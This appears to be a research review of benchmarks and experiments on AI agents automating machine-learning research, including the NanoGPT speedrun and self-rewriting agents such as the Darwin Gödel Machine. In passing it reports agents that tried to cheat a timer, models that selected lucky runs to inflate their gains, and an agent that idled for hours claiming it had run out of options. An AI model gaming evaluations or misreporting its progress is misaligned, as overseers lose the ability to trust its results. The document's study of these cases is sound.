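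1. The agent gets the code, a starting model and a quick, approximate test. It has four hours on one Nvidia B300 GPU to improve the algorithm.
2. The agent stops and hands over its code. Any weights it trained along the way don't count.
3. The code runs from the beginning for up to 12 hours.
4. A fixed evaluator, which the agent has never had access to, scores the last three saved versions of the model, and the best one counts.

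The original code goes through steps 3 and 4 as well, and its result is the baseline. Since the tasks use different units, Chi and colleagues convert all results to one scale. A model that knows nothing about the task scores 0, the baseline scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. Above the baseline, the formula is:

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (result − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

On the coding task, the baseline had a success rate of 12.7% and the best agent reached 13.8%. The optimum is 100%, so the agent closed 1.1 of the 87.3 points between the baseline and the optimum, which gives a score of 0.111. A result equal to the baseline scores 0.1, and the score falls proportionally to 0 for results below it.

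Chi and colleagues tested six models, most of them at several levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 290 attempts.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.250 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.191 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.174 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.145 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.135 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.117 |

The average over all attempts was 0.166. In 124 of them, the agent's code did worse than the original or produced no usable model.

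The scale makes the agents look weaker than they are, because the optimum is often out of reach. One task measures perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a language model is choosing between. The optimum is 1, but no model can reach it on ordinary text because it would have to predict every word with certainty. The baseline is 53.4, and on the logarithmic scale that Chi and colleagues use for this task, even an excellent perplexity of 10 would score only 0.48. The Sokoban task makes the agents look stronger. Opus 5 at medium effort, the study's best configuration, solved every test puzzle and averaged 0.288 over the ten tasks, but its average without Sokoban is 0.21.

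Chi and colleagues used a separate language model to identify what the agents had changed in the submitted code. Of the 263 submissions with a change it could classify, 96% altered how long training lasts or how often it saves the model. Only 122, or 46%, altered how the model learns. A third changed the loss, a quarter gave the model a new signal to learn from and 8% changed the training data, while others replaced the rule for updating the weights. The 122 submissions scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Without Sokoban, the gap shrinks to 0.182 against 0.128, and stronger models were more likely to change the learning procedure, so the change itself may explain only part of the gap.

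As agents' reasoning effort increased from the lowest to the highest setting, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

The highest scores came from known techniques. The original Sokoban code uses reinforcement learning, but the agents that solved every puzzle instead generated many puzzles, used a program to find the best move at each step, and trained the model to imitate those moves. This works well for Sokoban, but few of the tasks people want language models to learn have a program that can supply the best move.

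The perplexity task starts from code that removes 70% of a language model's weights in a single pass, with no training afterwards. One agent changed how the code selects weights to remove, then retrained the rest by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Perplexity improved from 53.4 to about 13, but the new method also took more computation, so it isn't clearly an algorithmic improvement.

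### Whether a method works elsewhere

AI4AI-Bench tests a new training procedure only on the problem the agent was working on. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) centers on testing new methods on other problems too. It has 140 tasks in 12 areas, from language models to robotics. In each task, the agent has to improve one component of a machine-learning system, such as the loss or the optimizer, and can't edit the rest. The agent gets the complete code of at least three strong human methods, including the best ones that Lyu and colleagues could reproduce.

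The rules are meant to let agents score well only by inventing a method. Agents can't search the web or train for longer than the human methods did, and the evaluator rejects models with too many weights. When Lyu and colleagues removed the size limit, some submissions beat the best human method just by using a bigger model.

Every task tests the agent's method in at least three settings, which may differ in dataset, environment or model size. In each setting, a method scores 0 if it matches the worst human method and 50 if it matches the best. The task score is the geometric mean of these scores, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. For example, a method that scores 80, 80 and 10 has an ordinary average of 57 but a task score of 40, which is lower than that of a method that scores 50 in all three settings.

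Gains in small models can vanish in large ones, so Lyu and colleagues shrink a task only if the human-designed methods keep their published ranking at the smaller size. A new method could still scale differently from those methods, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the most valuable methods do.

In the main experiment, agents had 20 actions per task, of which up to three could be tests.

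| | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| Best human methods | | 42.6 |

The human average is below 50 mainly because the best method in one setting is often not the best in another. At least one agent beat the human average in four of the 12 areas: robotics, optimization, deep learning and, by 0.1 points, language models. This is a stronger result than the overall averages suggest, because the agents had three tests per task, while the human methods were the best that whole research fields had produced over years.

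Evidence is mixed on whether the invented methods transfer to new settings. Each task includes one setting that differs markedly from the others. For most models, the gap between this setting and the rest narrowed from the first proposal to the final submission, so the agents weren't simply fitting their methods to familiar conditions. Methods from longer searches transferred less well. When Lyu and colleagues let two automated search methods, one based on TTT-Discover, work with only two of a task's three settings, scores in those two held steady or rose, while scores in the hidden one fell.

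Lyu and colleagues also compared invention with tuning by prompting agents either to devise a new method or to get the best result by engineering. The three weaker models did better with the engineering prompt, while Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well with both. Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had been shown and presented the combination as new. Truly new components were rare, and the agents seldom explained why these components should help.

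Another experiment tested whether agents could plan their own research. Five of the language-model tasks normally allow three full training runs of a model with 345 million parameters. Lyu and colleagues instead let agents divide the compute for the first two runs among up to 20 smaller tests. Human researchers work this way, but most of the agents did worse with the extra freedom. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of that compute.

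### How much depends on the baseline

Agents scored much lower on MLRC-Bench, an earlier benchmark released in 2025 with seven problems from machine-learning research competitions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MLRC-Bench* page lists results for seven agents, the best of which closed only about 9% of the gap between the starting code and the top human entry. The best agent on MLS-Bench reached 85% of the human score, but the two percentages don't show how much agents improved in a year because they are measured from different baselines. A score of zero on MLRC-Bench means no improvement on the starting code, while zero on MLS-Bench means doing only as well as the weakest of several established human methods.

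Two benchmarks from February 2026 show how much the choice of baseline matters. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 tasks from published papers. The agent gets a problem, a dataset and a measure of success, but no starting code. It has 24 hours on one GPU and can't see the test answers, the best published score or the method behind it. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, were already old, and more than 40% of attempts failed to produce a valid answer.

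Agents still beat the best published result on four of the 20 tasks in at least one run. One of these tasks is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The published record, 90.5% accuracy, came from a single fine-tuned language model. The agent reached 93.1% by fine-tuning two models and training a third, very simple one to combine their answers. On a task about what pronouns refer to, it beat a record from 2020 by fine-tuning a newer model. Both solutions are sound engineering, but neither needed a new method because the published records were easier to beat than they looked.

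In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) provide starting code for eight basic problems, such as learning from few examples or keeping old skills while learning new ones. They deliberately chose classic methods with plenty of room for improvement, and the agents made large gains. The best agent raised accuracy on the task of keeping old skills from 27% to 78%. Agents that tried many different ideas generally did better than those that kept refining one.

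| Benchmark | The agent starts with | Fixed or hidden | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4AI-Bench | Code for one algorithm | Final test hidden | The original code |
| MLS-Bench | Code for several strong methods | All but one component fixed | The best human methods |
| AIRS-Bench | A problem and data | Test answers and best published method hidden | The best published result |
| FML-bench | Code for a classic method | Evaluation code fixed | The classic method |

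FML-bench has weaker safeguards than the others. Its score is the best test result from three rounds of up to 100 steps each, so a method can win partly by luck. It also uses a faulty measure for one task, which is to prevent an attacker from telling whether an image was in a model's training data. The attacker scores 1 for perfect answers and 0.5 for guessing, and the benchmark treats a lower score as better. The attacker scored 0.811 against the baseline and 0.175 against the winning agent's model. But an attacker who is wrong that consistently can reverse every answer and score 0.825, so the winning model may protect privacy slightly less than the baseline.

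### Choosing the right experiments

None of these benchmarks had people work on the tasks under the same conditions as the agents. METR's 2024 benchmark, RE-Bench, did, with 71 attempts by human experts across seven AI research tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours and twice as high with 32.

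Agents have since become better at using long time budgets. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models up to 40 hours of GPU time per task. GPT-5, a 2025 model, still improved its solution after the first 30 hours in 21% of runs, compared with 43% for Claude Fable 5.1.

TasteVal, released in October, tests research judgement separately from programming skill. It has eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training data or modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep most details secret so that future models can't learn the answers. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the experiment code. Twenty-four experts, whose recent employers included OpenAI and Google DeepMind, used the same coding agent and had the same budget. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt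 became the expert baseline.

The main measure is how much experiment compute a model needs to match the expert. If the model takes 20 GPU hours to reach the score the expert finished with after 40, it is twice as efficient and gets a multiplier of 2. If the model finishes below the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. For example, if the expert took 10 GPU hours to reach the score the model finished with after 40, the model gets a multiplier of 0.25.

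Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, and most of the difference was the experts' pay. The experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the comparison doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 would beat an expert who works with AI.

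Across 20 models, the efficiency of the best ones doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. Their final scores, relative to the expert's, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Efficiency can grow faster than final scores because the last gains on a task take the most compute. If an expert reaches 90 points after 20 hours and 100 after 40, a model that reaches 100 after 20 hours and finishes at 110 is twice as efficient, but its final score is only 10% higher. The three-month doubling is therefore good evidence that models need fewer experiments to reach a good solution, but weak evidence that their best solutions are improving faster.

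This kind of efficiency matters for the feedback loop because it has the same effect as extra experiment compute, which might otherwise limit an automated laboratory. Jaffe and Sherburn add this effect to Cunningham and colleagues' model. On TasteVal, efficiency has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is close to the rate the loop needs to sustain itself, which is a doubling of total research input every 4.5 points. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself in a fully automated laboratory if each index point were also worth a little over 20% more AI researchers. Most of Cunningham and colleagues' estimated range for this figure is above that threshold. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would not sustain itself once more than about 30% went to experiments. They also assume that efficiency rises as quickly in frontier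 research as it does on eight tasks with a single GPU.

Thinking for longer may also have saved some compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 keep reasoning between experiments, it began to predict results and to set conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, but the runs cost 53% more. This fits the view that thinking can partly replace experiments, though the confidence interval for the efficiency gain includes zero.

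### Better experiments without new methods

Opus 5 was about as efficient as the best experts on four of TasteVal's tasks, with a multiplier of 1.12, but averaged only 0.25 on AI4AI-Bench. These results do not necessarily conflict, because TasteVal compares agents with people, while AI4AI-Bench measures their distance from a perfect score. Nobody knows how an expert would score on AI4AI-Bench in four hours.

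TasteVal also rewards good combinations of existing ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' submissions by novelty, and it found none with a component that was absent from the literature. The experts didn't invent anything either. About 20% of their submissions tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part. An agent can therefore beat the experts without inventing a method, and the experiment doesn't show that people are better at inventing methods under these conditions.

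Part of the gap comes from the age of the models. The strongest agent on MLS-Bench used Claude Opus 4.6. On TasteVal, Opus 4.5 had a multiplier of 0.14 on four tasks and Opus 4.8 had 0.84 on all eight, so Opus 4.6 was probably well below expert level at choosing experiments. This would explain why it wasted the compute it could allocate freely, and newer models might do much better. Age doesn't explain the low scores on AI4AI-Bench, which used models from the summer of 2026, but those agents had only four hours. A new method usually needs several rounds of failure and revision, and three tests or four hours allow few of them.

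Agents also do better when they know exactly what they are optimizing. In a variant of four TasteVal tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the validation data, so models had to build their own measure of progress. The efficiency multiplier fell by more than half for both Opus 5 (from 1.12 to 0.54) and Opus 4.5 (from 0.14 to 0.057). With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison had seen the scores. Such drops would matter in practice, though, because someone developing a new method rarely has a reliable score to follow. Models were also less careful than the best experts about chance results. The best experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and then ignored gains smaller than that variation, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

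A fairer test of invention would give experts and current agents the same long budget to develop a method, then test their methods on problems neither group had seen. TasteVal compares agents with humans and MLS-Bench tests whether methods transfer to new problems, but neither benchmark does both.

All of these benchmarks also leave out the choice of problem. *TastyBench* separates strategic taste (what to work on) from tactical taste (how to go about it), and TasteVal covers only the tactical side. For *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong and colleagues gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but were much worse at anticipating the specific approaches. Resembling later papers is an imperfect sign of a good idea, because a truly original proposal would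 score badly. In political economy, by contrast, Hall and Myers's *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading researcher had published but mostly failed to choose better questions.

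## The NanoGPT speedrun: agents and people on the same problem

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, begun in May 2024, to train a small language model as fast as possible. The code for every record is public, so researchers can start an agent from any past record and compare its progress with what people achieved from the same code. Unlike most benchmarks, the problem is also hard because dozens of skilled people have already spent up to two years on it.

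Each entry trains a model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text. Contestants can change almost anything in the training program, including the architecture, the optimizer and the kernels. Machines with the same chips differ slightly in speed, so contestants rerun the previous record on the machine they use for their own entry, and only the difference between the two times counts. In one case that METR describes, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the same code took 86.74 seconds on the contestant's machine. The new code took 86.22 seconds there, so the record fell by 0.52 seconds.

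The speedrun started from a program by Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025, made little progress until July, and then reached 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months. By March 2026 the record was 86 seconds. The largest percentage cuts came later that year. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists one entry that cut the record from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds. Brunborg's own entry, published on 28 October, cut it to 6.7 seconds.

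A separate optimizer track counts training steps (updates to the weights) instead of seconds. Contestants can change only the optimizer, the initial weights and settings such as the learning rate. Because the time per step doesn't matter, a method can win even if it makes every step slower, and contestants can use cheaper chips. *Automatic research from mathematics to AI research* (Wang, 2026) describes running Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on this track with only one or two nodes of A40 chips, which are much slower than H100s.

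### Where the speed-up came from

In April 2026 a researcher at METR, with help from Claude Code, classified the 77 records up to that March. Those records together had made training 31 times as fast. The table divides the gain by where each record's main idea came from.

| Origin | Example | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | Flash Attention 3, a library of fast kernels | 6.7x |
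| Adapted from existing work with major changes | Skip connections in the pattern of U-net, an image network | 3.0x |
| Invented in the contest | The Muon optimizer | 1.6x |

The three factors multiply to roughly the total. Imports dominated early on, when contestants were catching up with published research. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions.

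METR also rated how deep each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas account for about 21x of the 31x speedup, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for deeper ideas. One entry gained 30% largely by switching to FlexAttention, a feature that had just appeared in PyTorch.

How much a change shortens the contest run is a poor guide to its value elsewhere. Muon adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that a few strong directions don't dominate. It was later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, both vastly larger than the contest model. Most of the imported changes offered nothing new to people outside the contest, because they had come from outside it.

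Four of the 77 records credit an AI system together with a person. Their gains in Brunborg's list of records are small:

| AI system | Main change | Record (seconds) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | Communication between chips; skip connections | 159.4 to 157.5 | 1.2% |
| Locus | Several steps of the loss calculation in one kernel | 106.9 to 105.9 | 0.9% |
| Aster | Memory access in kernels | 92.1 to 91.68 | 0.5% |
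| Station | Learning rate; shorter texts early in training | 90.96 to 89.76 | 1.3% |

Together they cut training time by about 4%. *Aster* (2026) reports a 1.6% gain for its own system over an earlier record of 96.8 seconds. Other contestants had cut the time to 92.1 seconds before Aster's entry joined the official list, and some of Aster's savings may have overlapped with theirs.

METR rated all four entries as shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. But four entries are too few to show that AI's ideas are shallower than people's, and METR found them similar to a random sample of recent human entries. Station also discovered that one setting had no effect in the compiled program, a bug that contestants had missed for months. The record doesn't show how much people steered these systems, how often the systems failed or what the runs cost.

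The speedups from AI entries may be getting larger. In June 2026, a system from the company Recursive cut the time by 3%, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to a post by Wang on Backlist's *@ypwang61* page.

### What a 1% gain costs people

Whether an agent's gain is worth the money depends on what it would have cost to get the same gain from people. In July 2026 METR proposed comparing the two using the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent's gains on a problem equal what people would achieve for the same money. The agent achieves more than people would on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

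METR interviewed two contestants who had set about 30% of the records. They estimated that six of their records, which together saved 9.8%, had taken 142 hours, or about 14 hours per 1%. They spent most of that time on ideas that failed. For the other records, METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates were too low for the records where the contestants had given their own figures, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58. For records since January 2025, the result was about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

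The totals give a rough check. METR estimates that all human work on the contest up to April 2026 took 1,650 hours, or $250,000. The first $50,000 went to the early records, when contestants were importing known techniques and each 1% cut in training time cost only about $200. The remaining $200,000 cut the time by 57%, equivalent to about 84 successive 1% cuts at roughly $2,400 each.

The true labor per record is probably higher than the average of 24 hours in the interviews. One of the two contestants reported about 500 further hours of thinking and chatting about ideas over the year. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, which would more than double the average. The estimate also omits the work of people who wrote the papers that contestants drew on, and of anyone who tried and never set a record. Each contestant spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute over all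 of their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

METR found no sign that a 1% improvement became more expensive as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5 minutes. This roughly constant cost implies that β in the growth equation is close to zero. If β were zero for AI research generally, any increase in research effort from better AI would make progress accelerate, at least where labour is the only input.

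But the evidence for it is weak, as METR acknowledges. It covers a single doubling of speed and rests mainly on a language model's guesses about human effort, which can be far off. The model estimated about 7 hours for one record that the contestant remembered taking 40. Even if the hours are right, β may be higher than it looks. Both contestants said that ideas were getting harder to find but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to make up for it. AI assistants improved over the same period too. If each hour of work became more productive, then the difficulty rose even though the number of hours stayed constant.

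Brunborg's record involves a different problem, which is that a small model barely learns the many phrases and passages that recur only a few times in web text. Brunborg used the machine's processors, which earlier entries had left mostly idle, to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table lists the tokens that most often followed a given sequence. The model receives these as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some repeated passages, including one from *Moby-Dick*, its loss is below 0.2, compared with more than 3.4 for a model without hints.

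The new record cut the time by 83%, equivalent to about 178 successive cuts of 1%. At METR's rate, that would have taken some 2,800 hours, far more than METR's estimate for all the records of the contest's first two years. Brunborg almost certainly needed far fewer hours. METR warns that its method works poorly when progress comes in large jumps. A curve based on many small improvements can't predict how much work the next large idea will take. The contest had looked like a good case for the method partly because no entry since early 2025 had saved more than 8%.

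The jump is also hard to compare with earlier gains because Brunborg's entry adds a table that the model uses as memory and needs in order to reach the target. Most previous entries trained a better network in the same time, or the same network faster.

### What agents found for $10,000

METR gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, over five days. All of them started from record 78, which stood at 85.56 seconds in March 2026, and could use 32 H100 chips at once. METR did not give the agents access to the timer or the final check, because agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions.

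METR reran the models' programs at least 40 times each and found real gains of about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 1% for GPT-5.5. Every model had appeared to make progress at first, but the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns because these two had been selecting lucky runs. At METR's estimated rate, people would have gained around 4% for $10,000.

The expenditure horizons were zero for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, and between $600 and $3,300 for the other four models. These figures depend heavily on what human work costs, so METR repeated the calculation for the two best models with other assumptions.

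| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Dividing each horizon by the human cost gives the size of the gain at that point. For Opus 4.8, the gain is 0.12% in the top row, 1.32% in the middle row and 1.44% in the bottom row. The horizon more than quadruples between the last two rows, but the gain hardly changes. METR argues that the gain from using an agent is fairly robust to errors in the human cost. This holds if people are more expensive than METR assumed, but if they are much cheaper, the gain almost disappears and GPT-5.5 ranks above Opus 4.8.

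The agents probably wasted money. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs, because the agents had all 32 chips available throughout. METR expects a better harness to achieve the same gains for less money, but not much larger gains.

The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to merge into the official code. Those ideas accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, so the useful gains were closer to 0.9% and 0.5%.

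Most of Opus 4.8's gain came from shortening the training schedule by 60 steps and giving a larger share of it to the final stage, in which the model sees longer stretches of text. The maintainer accepted this as a good optimization. GPT-5.5 found data-loading delays in the logs from its training runs and rewrote the data-loading code, which saved 0.4%. The maintainer called this the "coolest one". The rejected changes were fitted too closely to the contest's target loss of 3.28. One stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of that target.

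Much of the rest was tuning. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its program, most of which combined different values for the same few settings. The maintainer described such work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it would be less useful for other models than the architectural and system changes that people often submit.

### Why agents lead at first and then fall behind

An agent that can beat people with a budget of $1,000 can't beat them with $10,000 just by being run ten times. METR explains this with what it calls the apple-picking model, in which possible improvements are like apples at different heights on a tree. An agent picks the low ones quickly and cheaply but can't reach the others. People are slower but can reach higher.

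Suppose each apple is worth a 0.1% gain. An agent can reach 15 of them at $100 each, while people can reach all of them at $250 each. With $1,000, the agent gains 1% and people gain 0.4%. After spending $1,500, the agent has picked every apple it can reach and stays at 1.5% however much more it spends, because running it again would find the same 15 apples. People reach 1.5% after spending $3,750, which is the expenditure horizon, and with $10,000 they gain 4%.

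The best plan in this example is to use the agent for the first $1,500 and then switch to people. That saves $2,250, since people would have charged $3,750 for the same gain. METR suggests that this saving, though harder to estimate, is a better guide to an agent's economic value than the horizon.

The model also predicts that an agent's performance on a problem depends on who has already worked on it. People pick apples from all over the tree, so they leave plenty of low ones, and an agent that comes after them does about as well relative to people as it would have done earlier. An agent that comes after another agent does worse, because the first has already taken the low apples. Record 78 already contained improvements by AI systems, so METR's agents may have done slightly worse than they would have on code written only by people.

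METR's results only roughly fit this picture. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 stopped making progress early, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept going as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, and each doubling of the budget added about as much as the one before. So there is no sharp limit on how far these newer models can get, but further progress becomes more expensive, and its cost rises faster than it does for people.

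Running more copies of one model adds only a limited gain to the feedback loop, and finding the harder improvements requires a better model. Progress would then depend on whether each new model is enough of an improvement over the last to help build the next.

### From repeating records to closing the gap

In 2025, agents had trouble with even the easy improvements. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, published that year, has 19 tasks based on successive records. In each task, the agent gets the code for one record and has to reproduce the next. Some versions include hints, which range from pseudocode to a description like one in a research paper. The reasoning models of the time struggled to reproduce the improvements even with detailed hints.

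By 2026 researchers were asking agents to make progress without hints, and the results were very different. In May, Intology, the company that built Locus, released NanoGPT-Bench. Agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100s, without internet access, to match five months of human progress. They recovered 9.3% of it. For scale, contestants cut the record from 140 to about 86 seconds in the five months from October 2025, and 9.3% of that saving is about 5 seconds.

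In the same month, the agents in Prime Intellect's first experiment set their record of 2,930 steps on the optimizer track, 60 fewer than the best human entry. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment* gives 3,500 steps for the standard version of Muon and 3,225 for the best public record when the runs began. The agents had a big advantage, though, because they could read other contestants' submissions, and they adopted some of the better methods posted during the runs. The winning entry, by Claude Opus 4.7, relied on a Muon variant called Contra-Muon, which Claude found in a public submission after Prime Intellect had restarted the agent.

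Prime Intellect also ran a version in which every idea had to pass a check for novelty, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The main runs were not fully autonomous. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent. Claude repeatedly reported that it had run out of options and waited for instructions, which left it idle for about 22 hours in the first run. In one early intervention, staff told the agents to keep improving on each new record instead of stopping once they had beaten 3,500 steps.

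Three months later, agents did far better without outside help. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs by 18 models on the optimizer track, all without internet access. The models started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps, and the best human entry, still awaiting approval, took 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 81.7% of the gap between the two. The table shows how much of the gap some models had closed after a day and by the end of their best run.

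| Model | After 24 hours | At the end | Length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 |

Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after 24 hours, or about 8 percentage points, so the first-day results don't establish a difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5. Much of Fable 5's final lead came from the longer run. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, so the final figures show what a model can do on a good attempt.

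The harness made less difference than the model. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps with Prime Intellect's own harness and 2,974 with the standard one, a gap no larger than the noise. *Prime Agent* (2026), which describes Prime Intellect's harness, also finds that it had little effect on final records, although it changed how models worked. Kimi K3 used the harness to write a function for quick trials and ran about 90 trials with it.

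Almost all of the models found the same good ideas, but the strongest models got more out of them. Weak models often dropped an idea after one bad run, or after a crash caused by their own bug. Strong models repeated borderline experiments, removed parts that no longer helped, and went back to rejected ideas once the rest of the program had changed. Late in its run, Fable 5 began to test pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. One idea it retried at a late stage saved 31 steps.

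Prime Intellect gave the agents a slightly high estimate of how noisy the results were, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise itself. In 42 runs, the agent found that results varied even with the same random seed, because the chips don't always add numbers in the same order. This variation is smaller than the difference between seeds, so comparing two programs on one seed can detect a smaller improvement with the same amount of compute.

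No run produced a fundamentally new method, even though Prime Intellect had removed internet access partly to encourage originality. All the winning techniques resembled ones in the literature.

### Why the results differ so much

Gains of 1.5% and 82% sound irreconcilable, but they measure progress from different places.

| Experiment (2026) | Starting point | Outside ideas | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
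| NanoGPT-Bench, May | Five months behind the human record | No internet | 9.3% of human progress |
| Prime Intellect, May | 3,500 steps | Public submissions | 60 steps ahead of people |
| METR, July | Record 78, from March | Models didn't know later records | 1.5% less time |
| Prime Intellect, August | 3,290 steps, 690 behind people | No internet | 81.7% of the gap |

METR's agents started from code that contestants had already improved 77 times. Fable 5 started well behind the best human entry and had information that a better method existed. It cut the number of training steps by 17%, but that doesn't show how much training time the new method would save.

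Catching up also takes less work than leading. METR estimates that importing an idea takes about two hours of work per 1% gain, while inventing one takes roughly eight times as long. Agents without internet access can also still remember published improvements. When METR tried starting agents from a record of November 2024, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one from a later record. METR discarded those runs and started from record 78 instead, and no model then showed any knowledge of later records. Prime Intellect's agents may have remembered some of the optimizer research they needed, so closing 82% of the gap doesn't show that they did 82% of the work behind it.

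Access to other people's ideas probably explains much of the May result. GPT-5.5 reached 2,950 steps with that access, but only 3,234 without it in August. The difference in compute also explains some of the gap. The two agents in May shared 14,000 chip-hours, while GPT-5.5's best run in August used about 210, or little more than a day on eight chips.

Budget is a less likely reason for the difference between METR's result and Fable 5's. A run of 8.7 days on eight chips uses about 1,670 chip-hours, which would cost about $5,000 at $3 an hour, before model fees. METR allowed up to $10,000.

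That leaves the model. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments, so their results can be roughly compared. By early June, before Recursive's entry, contestants had cut the time by 6.8% from METR's starting point. Opus 4.8's 1.5% is a little over a fifth of that, and GPT-5.5's 1% is about 15%. Opus 4.8 did better on the optimizer track, where it closed 39% of the gap, but GPT-5.5 did worse, closing 8%, so that track isn't simply an easier test. Fable 5's result therefore probably reflects a real improvement over the models METR tested. Measuring how far its expenditure horizon has moved would require a run on the speed track from a recent record, with human costs for comparison.

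The tests AI companies describe in their safety reports wouldn't show this. According to Prime Intellect, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the speedrun with a single H100 for less than a day, and Anthropic's comparable test has models speed up training on an ordinary processor. Fable 5 made half of its progress after the first day.

METR points out that people working with agents might outperform either alone, but nobody has measured this on the speedrun. A trial to measure it would have to give some contestants AI help and withhold it from others.

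## Experiments in which research agents rewrite themselves

The agents on the NanoGPT speedrun improved a training program but not themselves. In a few other experiments, an agent rewrites its own code or a model changes its own weights. These experiments come closest to testing recursive self-improvement, because the system being improved is also the one making the improvements. But as the literature reviews point out, a rising score doesn't show that the system got better at making improvements.

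### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The forerunner of these experiments is a coding agent from 2025. It takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests:

1. The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with one simple agent.
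2. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
3. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
4. The new agent attempts coding tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it tried on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model inside the agent never changed, so the gains came from the harness. For example, the original agent could only view or replace whole files, while later ones could work on a few lines at a time. Some later agents also attempted a task several times and chose the best answer. That takes more computation, so part of the gain may not be an algorithmic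 improvement.

In a control experiment, the original agent made every modification, and the gains tapered off quickly. This is good evidence that the modified agents had become better at modifying agents. But the original agent was deliberately basic, and a better editing tool helps an agent edit any code, including its own. An agent that starts with good tools may therefore gain much less.

The best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their own parents, so a low-scoring agent can still lead to better ones. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which therefore judges an agent by how well its descendants do.

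### How AIDE² works

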